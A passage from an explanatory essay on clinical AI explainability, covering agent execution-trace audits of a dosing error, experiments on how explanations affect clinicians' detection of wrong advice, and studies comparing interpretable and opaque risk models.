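A doctor can read the four-step apixaban trace in under a minute. In the audit test, the systems made a median of 16 to 55 recorded tool calls per case. Some logs were so long that the researchers had to split them into parts before another model could mark them. A doctor with ten minutes can't check a log that long, so she would need something to direct her to the step that matters.

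Feature scores such as SHAP are poor at showing where an agent's run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues tested them on 50 runs of an agent that handled airline bookings. A language model read each run's log, without being given the outcome, and flagged six kinds of fault, such as using the wrong tool or losing track of the facts. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the flags and used SHAP to score each flag's importance. The scores showed which kinds of fault were associated with failure across all the runs, but not where a particular run went wrong, because the flags didn't record when each fault occurred.

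The logs were more informative. The agent lost track of the facts in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The apixaban error was of this kind, since the agent acted on a fact that was no longer true. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because the agent could notice such mistakes and try again.

The sample was small, and the tasks were not medical. The percentages imply 19 failed runs, but the paper reports 22 elsewhere. Difficult bookings may cause both confusion and failure, so the ratio doesn't show how many failures better tracking would prevent.

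A hospital could instead ask a language model to summarise each log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compared this with a more structured method on 548 logs from agents answering general questions. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into separate requirements.
2. At each step in the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as met, and points to the evidence for each.
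3. Ordinary software checks that the evidence is really in the log and discards any claim that points to nothing.
4. The software compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent acts as though a requirement is met and the log contains no evidence for it, the software labels the requirement "ungrounded".
5. A language model turns the resulting report into readable prose and may not add anything to it.

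To test the reports, a person read 32 of the logs and wrote a reference report for each. On a strict measure from 0 to 1, the structured method's reports averaged 0.816. Reports from a model that filled in the same form in one pass averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero. The structured method did worst, at 0.644, on logs that contained mostly the agent's own reasoning and few explicit tool calls.

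People judged 12 of 26 direct prose summaries to be unfaithful to the log, although they found most of the summaries reasonably complete. A language model was much more lenient. Of the 23 summaries that both rated for overall quality, people approved 22% and the model approved 83%. So a hospital can't safely use one model to summarise the logs and another to approve the summaries, at least not without having people check a sample.

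Applied to the apixaban case, the structured method would catch the error only if the first step produced the right requirement:

| Requirement | Does the agent treat it as met? | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the patient's creatinine | Yes | 1.6 mg/dL | Supported |
| Find the patient's latest creatinine | Yes | None that 1.6 is the latest | Ungrounded |

Knowing that the result has to be recent takes medical knowledge, which the method doesn't supply. In a hospital, a clinician or pharmacist would probably have to write the requirements for common decisions in advance, as the clinicians did for the audit questions.

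### When several agents share an early mistake

Some systems divide the work among several agents. One might summarise the chart, a second choose the dose and a third review the prescription. If the first writes "creatinine 1.6" and leaves out the date, the second will calculate the dose correctly from that number. The third may repeat the calculation, get the same answer and approve the order. The doctor sees a recommendation that two agents support, but neither had the date needed to tell whether the creatinine result was too old to use.

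The reviewing agent would be more useful if it went back to the chart. It could then find the 1.2 for itself, unless it ran the same search and chose the same result as the first agent. A doctor can check the log to see what each agent received. If the reviewer received only the summary, its approval shows at most that the calculation was right.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* reports errors of this kind. In 10 of the 50 cases in which physicians rejected the agent's reasoning, the problem was how it had handled the image. The image-analysis component missed something or described a finding that wasn't there, and later steps relied on the mistake. Vineis and colleagues cite a finding by Mazhar and colleagues that testing only the final answer misses some failures of this kind, because the bad information is visible only in the trace.

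### Physicians prefer a visible trace

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* mainly examined how physicians respond to seeing an agent's steps. The researchers took 315 cases from medical exams, textbooks and image quizzes that each required an image to answer. They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3 with tools on, o3 with tools off, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians then judged the results without knowing which model had produced them.

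Physicians preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 265 of these cases (84%), but its final answer was right in only 110 of all the cases (34.9%). Since only 110 answers were right, the preferred reasoning must have led to a wrong answer in at least 155 cases. The scoring was also lenient, because the models could name up to five answers, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the output as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

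The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the tool-using version first 154 times, and it was wrong in 49 of those cases. These 49 cases make up 23.9% of its 205 wrong answers, and the researchers call this over-reliance.

This figure doesn't measure how often physicians would have followed wrong advice, because a physician ranking three answers has to put one first, even if all three are wrong and the physician would adopt none. The physicians also ranked the tool-using version first for 105 of its 110 right answers, so their rankings distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. The study can't show whether the trace helped them do this or whether they relied on their own medical knowledge.

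The rankings also cause a problem when the researchers compare o3 with and without its tools. They count a right answer as distrusted if physicians ranked it second or third. By this measure, physicians distrusted 4.6% of the right answers from the version with tools and 52.9% of those from the version without. But when both versions were right, only one could be ranked first. The version with tools came first in nearly all the cases it got right, so the other version had little chance of being ranked first for a right answer. The gap between these percentages accounts for more than half of the overall reduction in errors that the researchers attribute to the visible tools.

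In 119 of the 265 cases, physicians preferred the agent mainly because it had cited literature or guidelines. But the systems in the audit test did poorly on guideline citations, and many of the passages they cited did not support the claim. The ratings don't show whether the physicians opened the sources.

In another 69 cases, the physicians were reassured because the agent had picked out the relevant region of the image. The researchers say this proved the model was really interpreting the image, but the log can show only that the agent enlarged the upper left lung, not that the enlarged image affected its diagnosis. A heat map over a lump has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what a classifier recognised there.

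Physicians sometimes had good reason to object to a trace. In 15 of the 50 cases they rejected, the agent had found relevant literature but misapplied it. A reader can detect this error only by seeing both the source and the conclusion. In 21 others, the agent repeated itself without making progress, and the physicians found the trace unreliable and slow to read.

The researchers used o3, already an older model, because newer models did not show users the details of their tool calls. A hospital that wants clinicians to see these details may therefore need to record them with its own software.

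### What the log leaves out

A log contains only the searches an agent made, so a reader has to know that a search should be there to notice that it is missing. The apixaban trace, for example, contains no search of the patient's medication list. Under the label, the 5 mg dose is also halved for patients who take certain other drugs, such as the antifungal ketoconazole. If this patient takes ketoconazole, the agent's recommendation of 2.5 mg is right, but for a reason that appears in neither its explanation nor its log. A doctor who corrected the creatinine and changed the dose to 5 mg would then have introduced an error.

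Chatrath and colleagues could measure omissions because clinicians had listed in advance which parts of the record each question required. The systems consulted 69% to 90% of these parts on average, but their reports covered 60% to 84% of the required findings, so an agent can search the right part of the record and still omit a required finding. Such lists are rare outside tests. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess the traceability of evidence less consistently than they assess accuracy.

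An empty search result can also mislead. If an agent searches for creatinine results only within the current admission and finds none, the patient may still have been tested earlier. A reader can tell this from the log only if it records the limits of the search as well as the result.

The hospital's record can also lack relevant facts. The patient may have lost 5 kg since she was last weighed, which would bring her under the weight limit, or another hospital may have measured her creatinine yesterday. A log of the system's searches in this record cannot show either fact, so someone has to weigh her and ask about recent tests elsewhere.

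For common decisions, a hospital can write rules that catch known omissions. Its software could block an apixaban order until the log contains the latest creatinine with its date, a recent weight and the current medication list. This would have stopped the order in the example without anyone having to explain why the agent used the old result. Less common decisions will have no such rules, so the doctor still has to work out what the agent should have looked for.

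## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the system is wrong?

A clinician who follows a tool every time will never catch one of its mistakes, but her average accuracy will still rise if the tool is right more often than she is. Average accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice errors. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. Clinicians who see only its output get 72 of those 80 right and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 82. Clinicians who also see an explanation get 78 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, for a total of 84. The explanation makes clinicians more accurate overall, although they catch 6 of the tool's mistakes instead of 10.

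An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians notice errors only if it includes cases where the tool is wrong and reports them separately. Asking clinicians how much they trust the tool is no substitute, because those who saw explanations would probably report more trust. In one study, physicians in 84% of cases preferred the reasoning of an agent that showed its steps, even though most of its answers were wrong.

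### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes two experiments that make this separation. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier gave an answer for every photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw ten right answers and two wrong ones.

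One group saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. It had no access to the classifier's calculation, so it could describe the real basis of the decision only by luck. The experiment therefore tests how a plausible explanation affects its reader.

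The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the advice:

| Advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With explanations, the losses in the middle column were all larger than the 14.6 points for the answer alone, so the explanations did not help people notice errors. The advice that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an account of the published version, gives the same figures for the written explanation and for the losses with the answer alone.

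The evidence is strongest for a larger gap between the effects of right and wrong advice when clinicians saw written explanations. The gap was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 points with the answer alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032). Neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant by itself. The p-value is also only moderately convincing because the researchers made three comparisons, testing each kind of explanation against the answer alone.

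The high averages in the last column depend on the ten-to-two mix of right and wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a weaker classifier, the explanation would lower average accuracy once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's researchers, had criticised explanations of individual predictions in 2021. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, she says that the model hurt people's performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right, and that they benefited overall because the model was very good.

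The average improvement came mostly from harmless moles. Across all four kinds of advice, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on these moles, sparing people some needless worry, but by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas.

### Why a true statement can mislead

GPT-4V seldom described features that were not there. In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could see that this was true, but some harmless moles are lopsided too, so it did little to show whether this one was a melanoma. A dermatologist would know that, but someone who had just read a short guide to melanoma probably would not.

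Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, written explanations they rated as poor still raised lay people's accuracy about 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs did. People evidently followed this correct advice for some reason other than the quality of the explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that prose persuades because it takes less effort to use. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, while a paragraph gives them a finished argument.

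### Physicians with little to lose

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The classifier was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases.

In a study by Matthew Groh and colleagues, reported in HealthDay's *Deep Learning Improves Diagnostic Accuracy for Skin Diseases* (2024), generalists correctly diagnosed skin diseases from photographs 19% of the time and dermatologists 38%, although they could offer up to four diagnoses. These low figures don't mean they were bad doctors, because a photograph leaves out how long the patient has had the rash, whether it itches and whether a tick has bitten her recently.

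With the classifier's help, the physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only its answer, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with a written explanation. The order was reversed for lay people. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the answer alone, which is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point gap between the answer alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with written explanations being anything from 21 points worse than the answer alone to 4 points better.

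Wrong advice did not significantly change the physicians' accuracy with any kind of explanation, and no change exceeded 2.1 points. According to the abstract of the published version, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, the physicians "remained resilient, benefiting irrespective of the AI model's accuracy". The claim that they benefited irrespective of accuracy is overstated, since they showed no measurable benefit when the classifier was wrong.

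The first part is also doubtful, because the physicians started with few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could have changed. Only about half of them, roughly 76, gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and together they saw about 190 wrong answers from the classifier. If they were initially right in 11.5% of those cases, wrong advice could have changed about 22 correct diagnoses in the whole experiment, or five or six for each kind of explanation. The lay people were initially right about 70% of the time, so they had far more correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

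Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. Suppose the photograph shows Lyme disease and a physician thinks it is ringworm. The classifier wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, and she changes her answer. She has followed bad advice, but both her answers score zero. To measure how well physicians resist bad advice, we would have to count how often they switched to the classifier's wrong answer.

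The physicians also didn't follow a lot of good advice. A doctor who copied every answer from the classifier would have been right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time with its help. They included the right diagnosis among their three about 60% of the time, so they often took the suggestion seriously without putting it first. A doctor who is reluctant to follow any advice will resist wrong advice, but this isn't appropriate reliance because the doctor will resist good advice too.

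### Whether expertise protects

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if their answers were correct only when the classifier's were. After adjustment for other differences, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

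However, someone can meet this definition without deferring to the classifier. A physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would, 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), misdiagnose both of two cases where the advice was wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. Part of the difference between students and physicians may be that physicians know more dermatology.

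The same problem affects the finding that the people who most needed help were the most easily misled. Among lay people, deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the advice, and the others 72.5%. But participants were classed as non-deferential if they correctly judged at least one of the two photographs shown with wrong advice. One photograph out of 12 is worth 8.3 percentage points, which is more than the 6.7-point gap between the groups.

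In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes the difference between experts and beginners to how they use an explanation. An expert can test it against what she already knows, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, and the lopsided mole is a good example, but an experiment in which the physicians could name only one rash in nine can't establish it.

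### Confidence and the order of advice

An explanation that doesn't make a physician more accurate might still help her recognise when she is likely to be wrong, so that she can refer the patient or order a biopsy. Xu and colleagues measured this by the correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.08 for physicians without help and 0.49 for those with written explanations. It persisted with written explanations even when the classifier was wrong, while the other kinds of advice weakened it.

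This is the study's best result for explanations, though only about 38 physicians saw each kind of advice. For lay people the effect was reversed, and written explanations weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy when the classifier was wrong.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the advice. Half gave their own answer before seeing it. The other half saw the advice at once, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for both physicians and lay people.

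Even so, the preprint's abstract says that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the classifier was wrong. The published abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stick too closely to the first answer they see. The most striking figure behind the claim is that, among physicians given written explanations, the proportion labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people, and the label has the faults described above.

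### Heat maps from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73% of the time.

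For some cases, the researchers deliberately biased the model that gave the advice. One version, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. When the model was biased, the maps marked parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a real chance of noticing the problem.

The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be larger, but even at the top of the confidence interval, 7.2 points, heat maps would have left more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered. The normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

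This experiment is important because most of the harm remained even though the explanations pointed to the fault. A clinician looking at a single explanation map has to decide whether the model is wrong or has detected something she can't see. About two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way, so they had little reason to suspect the model.

This result also makes it seem more likely that the physicians in the dermatology study were resilient because their starting accuracy was low. The clinicians here were also trained, but they started with higher accuracy, and wrong advice lowered it by about 11 points.

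### Explanations that name a feature

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that heat maps leave readers to infer the reason for a diagnosis. They built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, so that readers have a specific reason to confirm or reject.

Dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses with this system than with one without explanations, but their accuracy was not significantly better. Their trust in the system was reportedly 17.5% higher, and it reportedly did not fall when the system displayed low certainty, which would mean they were not using the most direct warning they had.

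A later experiment did find better accuracy with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 79.9% with the system's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. On 16 images, an improvement of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist.

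The dermatologists looked at more places in the image when they disagreed with the system, which suggests they took the disagreement as a reason to look harder, as a good safeguard should make them do. But the average gain of 2.8 points doesn't show whether they caught more of the system's errors or followed more of its correct answers. In the experiment with lay people, following the system was enough on its own to raise the average by a similar amount.

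### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's explanation is usually part of its advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when such advice is wrong. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups and gave each physician six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received only correct advice. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three cases.

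The physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each of them. All of these physicians had taken a course on using AI that covered how to assess its output critically, so this kind of training doesn't remove automation bias.

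The trial can't separate the harm caused by the reasoning from the harm caused by the diagnosis, because no group received the diagnosis alone. But it does show that a language model's mistakes can make physicians much less accurate, even when they start with a good chance of being right. This conflicts with a simple reading of the dermatology study, that expertise alone protects doctors from persuasive text.

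### Counting favourable studies

Reviews of this research tend to sound more encouraging than the experiments above. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ten articles, out of 778 screened, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the kind of explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten.

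This count weights every study equally, regardless of size. Of the ten studies, one involved two physicians, one involved ten, one involved thirteen, and one did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The largest asked 295 physicians in Taiwan for their opinions of explainable tools. Those who found a tool's results easier to understand also said they were more willing to use it, which is an association between two opinions. Small studies also can't support a finding of "no effect". Even the 153 physicians in the dermatology study were too few to establish whether an 8-point difference was real.

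The broader 2026 review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues found that trust rose with explanations in 24 of 33 assessments, and performance improved in 23 of 34. But average performance can improve even when explanations make wrong advice more harmful. In the experiment with the 623 lay people, wrong advice did the most damage when it came with written explanations. The experiment would still count as an improvement, because written explanations raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the answer alone.

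A study that contains no wrong advice is even less informative. When the tool is always right, any feature that makes people follow it will improve their performance, whether it is a sound reason or a reassuring colour scheme. Many of the 23 favourable results out of 34 may therefore reflect persuasion, and we can't tell from the count how many reflect people learning to spot errors.

One of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed did look at wrong advice. In that study, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 physicians and pharmacists a tool for prescribing chemotherapy, with several kinds of explanation. The participants were more inclined to accept the tool's recommendations when it explained them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

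### What clinicians do with explanations

In earlier interviews, Naiseh and colleagues asked physicians and pharmacists in cancer care how they used a tool's explanations. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or too complicated, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or looked for reasons that agreed with what they had already decided.

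An explanation is least useful to someone who reads it for confirmation. Suppose a pharmacist already thinks a dose is right, and the tool agrees and gives five reasons. She finds the one she had in mind and approves the order. If one of the other four cites a kidney result from before the patient's last round of treatment, she will miss it. Naiseh and colleagues propose adding friction, such as a suggestion that conflicts with the user's assumption or a step that requires the user to confirm the decision. However, several of their interviewees had said they would be reluctant to use a tool that took a lot of work to understand.

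Clinicians told Rahman and colleagues (2026) that explanations matter most when they first use a tool, which makes sense if explanations help them learn how it behaves. In the first few weeks, a doctor could learn that a sepsis score rises whenever somebody orders blood cultures, and she would no longer need to be told each time. But a tool can also go wrong later, for instance after the hospital changes how it records a laboratory result, and explanations won't help her notice if she has stopped reading them.

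Rahman and colleagues also point out that explanation methods can disagree, as they did about lactate and age in the sepsis example. Seeing two conflicting explanations might make a doctor suspicious of a good prediction. If the doctor saw only the most agreeable explanation, it might reassure them about a bad one.

### When an explanation can expose an error

An explanation can help a clinician notice a mistake only if it looks different when the tool is wrong. GPT-4V's explanations of the mole diagnoses mostly looked the same either way, because the researchers had asked for reasons supporting whatever the classifier decided, and the model could generate reasons for either diagnosis. The heat maps from the biased models looked different, but the clinicians did not know what the difference meant.

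The difference is much easier to see in some tasks than in others. In the apixaban case, any prescriber who reads "creatinine 1.6, measured five months ago" in the explanation can see that she should look for a newer result. She doesn't need to know how the agent works or have a strong opinion about the dose. Explanations for a diagnosis from a photograph are seldom so decisive, because the features that suggest one rash often occur in others.

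Clinicians need expertise to recognize a wrong explanation, but the most expert may gain the least from explanations. In a study included in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, Gaube and colleagues showed physicians X-rays with and without marks that explained the advice. The marks made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate but had no significant benefit for radiologists, perhaps because they had already seen the abnormality. The paper's title attributes the benefit to *correct* advice, so the study is evidence that the physicians who benefited used good advice better, not that they rejected bad advice.

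The experiments provide little evidence on timing, but they do give good reason to try having doctors write down their own diagnosis before the tool displays its answer. A doctor who does this will know at once if the two differ, and the dermatologists in the eye-tracking study looked more closely when they disagreed with the tool. Xu and colleagues suggest a short explanation for routine cases and fuller evidence, including features that count against the tool's answer, when the two disagree. The doctor would then have her own reasons for a different diagnosis to weigh against the tool's written argument. Recording a diagnosis first would not help when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake.

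## Does explainability cost accuracy?

The claim that explainability reduces accuracy can mean three things. A hospital that insists on a readable model may have to accept a less accurate one. If a developer has a language model produce explanations, its answers may get worse. And clinicians will spend some of their limited time and attention reading explanations instead of examining patients.

For risk scores built from tables of patient data, a readable model is usually only slightly less accurate than an opaque one, and the difference is often too small to measure. The difference can be larger for images and free text.

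### Why a project rejected its most accurate model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, they ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time. The project chose logistic regression instead, although its AUC was lower, at 0.77.

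The reason was the misleading link between asthma and lower risk. A third program, less accurate than the networks but readable, had printed this link as a rule. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too and would recommend sending asthmatic patients home, without the intensive care that had kept earlier asthmatic patients alive.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma pattern in the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

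So in this case readability did seem to cost accuracy, and the researchers paid the price. Caruana and colleagues went back to the problem two decades later to see whether they had to. They used a type of model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting score, fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of inputs that matter in combination. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total s into a probability. A starting score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. If a patient is 86, her age adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If her other inputs add nothing, her score is about −0.85 and her risk is about 30%. A doctor can follow that sum and look at the whole curve for temperature.

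The table gives the AUC of this model and four others on two tasks, predicting death from pneumonia and predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
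| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model with curves and pairs was the best on the first task and practically tied for the best on the second, but the table doesn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues used the pneumonia dataset on which the old networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, which would put the networks at roughly 0.86, level with the readable model. They didn't test the readable model on the other dataset, where the networks' lead was 0.09, so we don't know whether it would have closed that gap.

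### What the researchers could see in the readable model

The new model had learned the asthma pattern, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, since such patients may get care sooner. The rules from the 1990s had not revealed either of these additional patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, says the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, without anyone knowing. This supports the decision to reject that network.

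The curves also exposed a problem in the records. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero for anyone whose pulse was normal or unmeasured.

The asthma case also shows why measured accuracy can be misleading. Asthmatic patients in the old records died less often, so deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC on those records slightly. But the edited model would be a better guide to which patients a hospital can safely send home. Some of the accuracy lost by using a readable model may therefore come from removing patterns that would lead to unsafe decisions.

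Even an interpretable model can be too large to check in full. An expert could look at all 56 terms in the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456. For that model, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Unlike SHAP scores for an opaque model, these terms are part of the model's calculation. But a doctor who looks at six terms out of 4,456 is unlikely to find another misleading pattern like the asthma rule.

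### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She says that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are a properly prepared table of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure.

Rudin also objects to the way researchers usually make the comparison. They run several methods on a fixed dataset and report which one scored highest. In practice, a data scientist who finds a mistake in the results, such as the heart rates of zero, fixes the data and tries again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, they were able to correct the data and some false assumptions,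 which improved the predictions far more than the choice of method did.

Rudin's other argument is about mistakes in use. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If people enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. She says a model with three short rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. A hospital tool that reads the electronic record avoids these typing errors, though it can still pick up old or wrong entries.

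Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions. This is partly because a hospital can hardly prove that no such model exists, even if it can show that competent people tried to build one and failed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also prefers models that are interpretable by design over both post-hoc explanations and trusting a tool's track record.

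Much of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but people may be less likely to bring such applications to someone who specialises in readable models.

### Comparisons on tables of patient data

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods from 71 clinical studies. The two performed equally well on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did better in the 137 with a high risk of bias, by an average equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models therefore seems to come from flawed studies.

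However, the review compared logistic regression with machine learning, not strictly readable models with opaque ones. The machine-learning method it found most often was the classification tree, which is often readable itself. The typical study also had only about 1,250 patients, and complex methods tend to need more data than that to show an advantage. The finding of no average difference also has a margin of error. With logistic regression at 0.75, machine learning's true average could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78.

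Later reviews of single conditions found similar problems. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had an average of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). Small samples probably explain some of that spread, so a hospital should not use the 0.98 as an estimate of its own results.

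*Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* covers a disease in which worn bones and discs in the neck press on the spinal cord. A regression with three inputs had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, which researchers had confirmed on outside patients. Some machine-learning models did much better, up to 0.93, but nobody had tested any of them on outside patients. One used 1,032 scan measurements with only about 0.08 outcomes per measurement, which implies roughly 80 patients with the outcome. With so few outcomes per measurement, a model can easily find coincidental patterns.

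*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. It tested ten models, including logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network and two tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. The main readable model was an explainable boosting machine, a close relative of the model Caruana and colleagues used.

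Using 37 facts about each person, the readable model had an AUC of 0.8430. The best of the ten models, a tabular foundation model called TabICL, had 0.8440, and plain logistic regression had 0.8405. In 1,000 pairs of people, each with one person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, TabICL would rank about one more pair correctly than the readable model. TabICL took about 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

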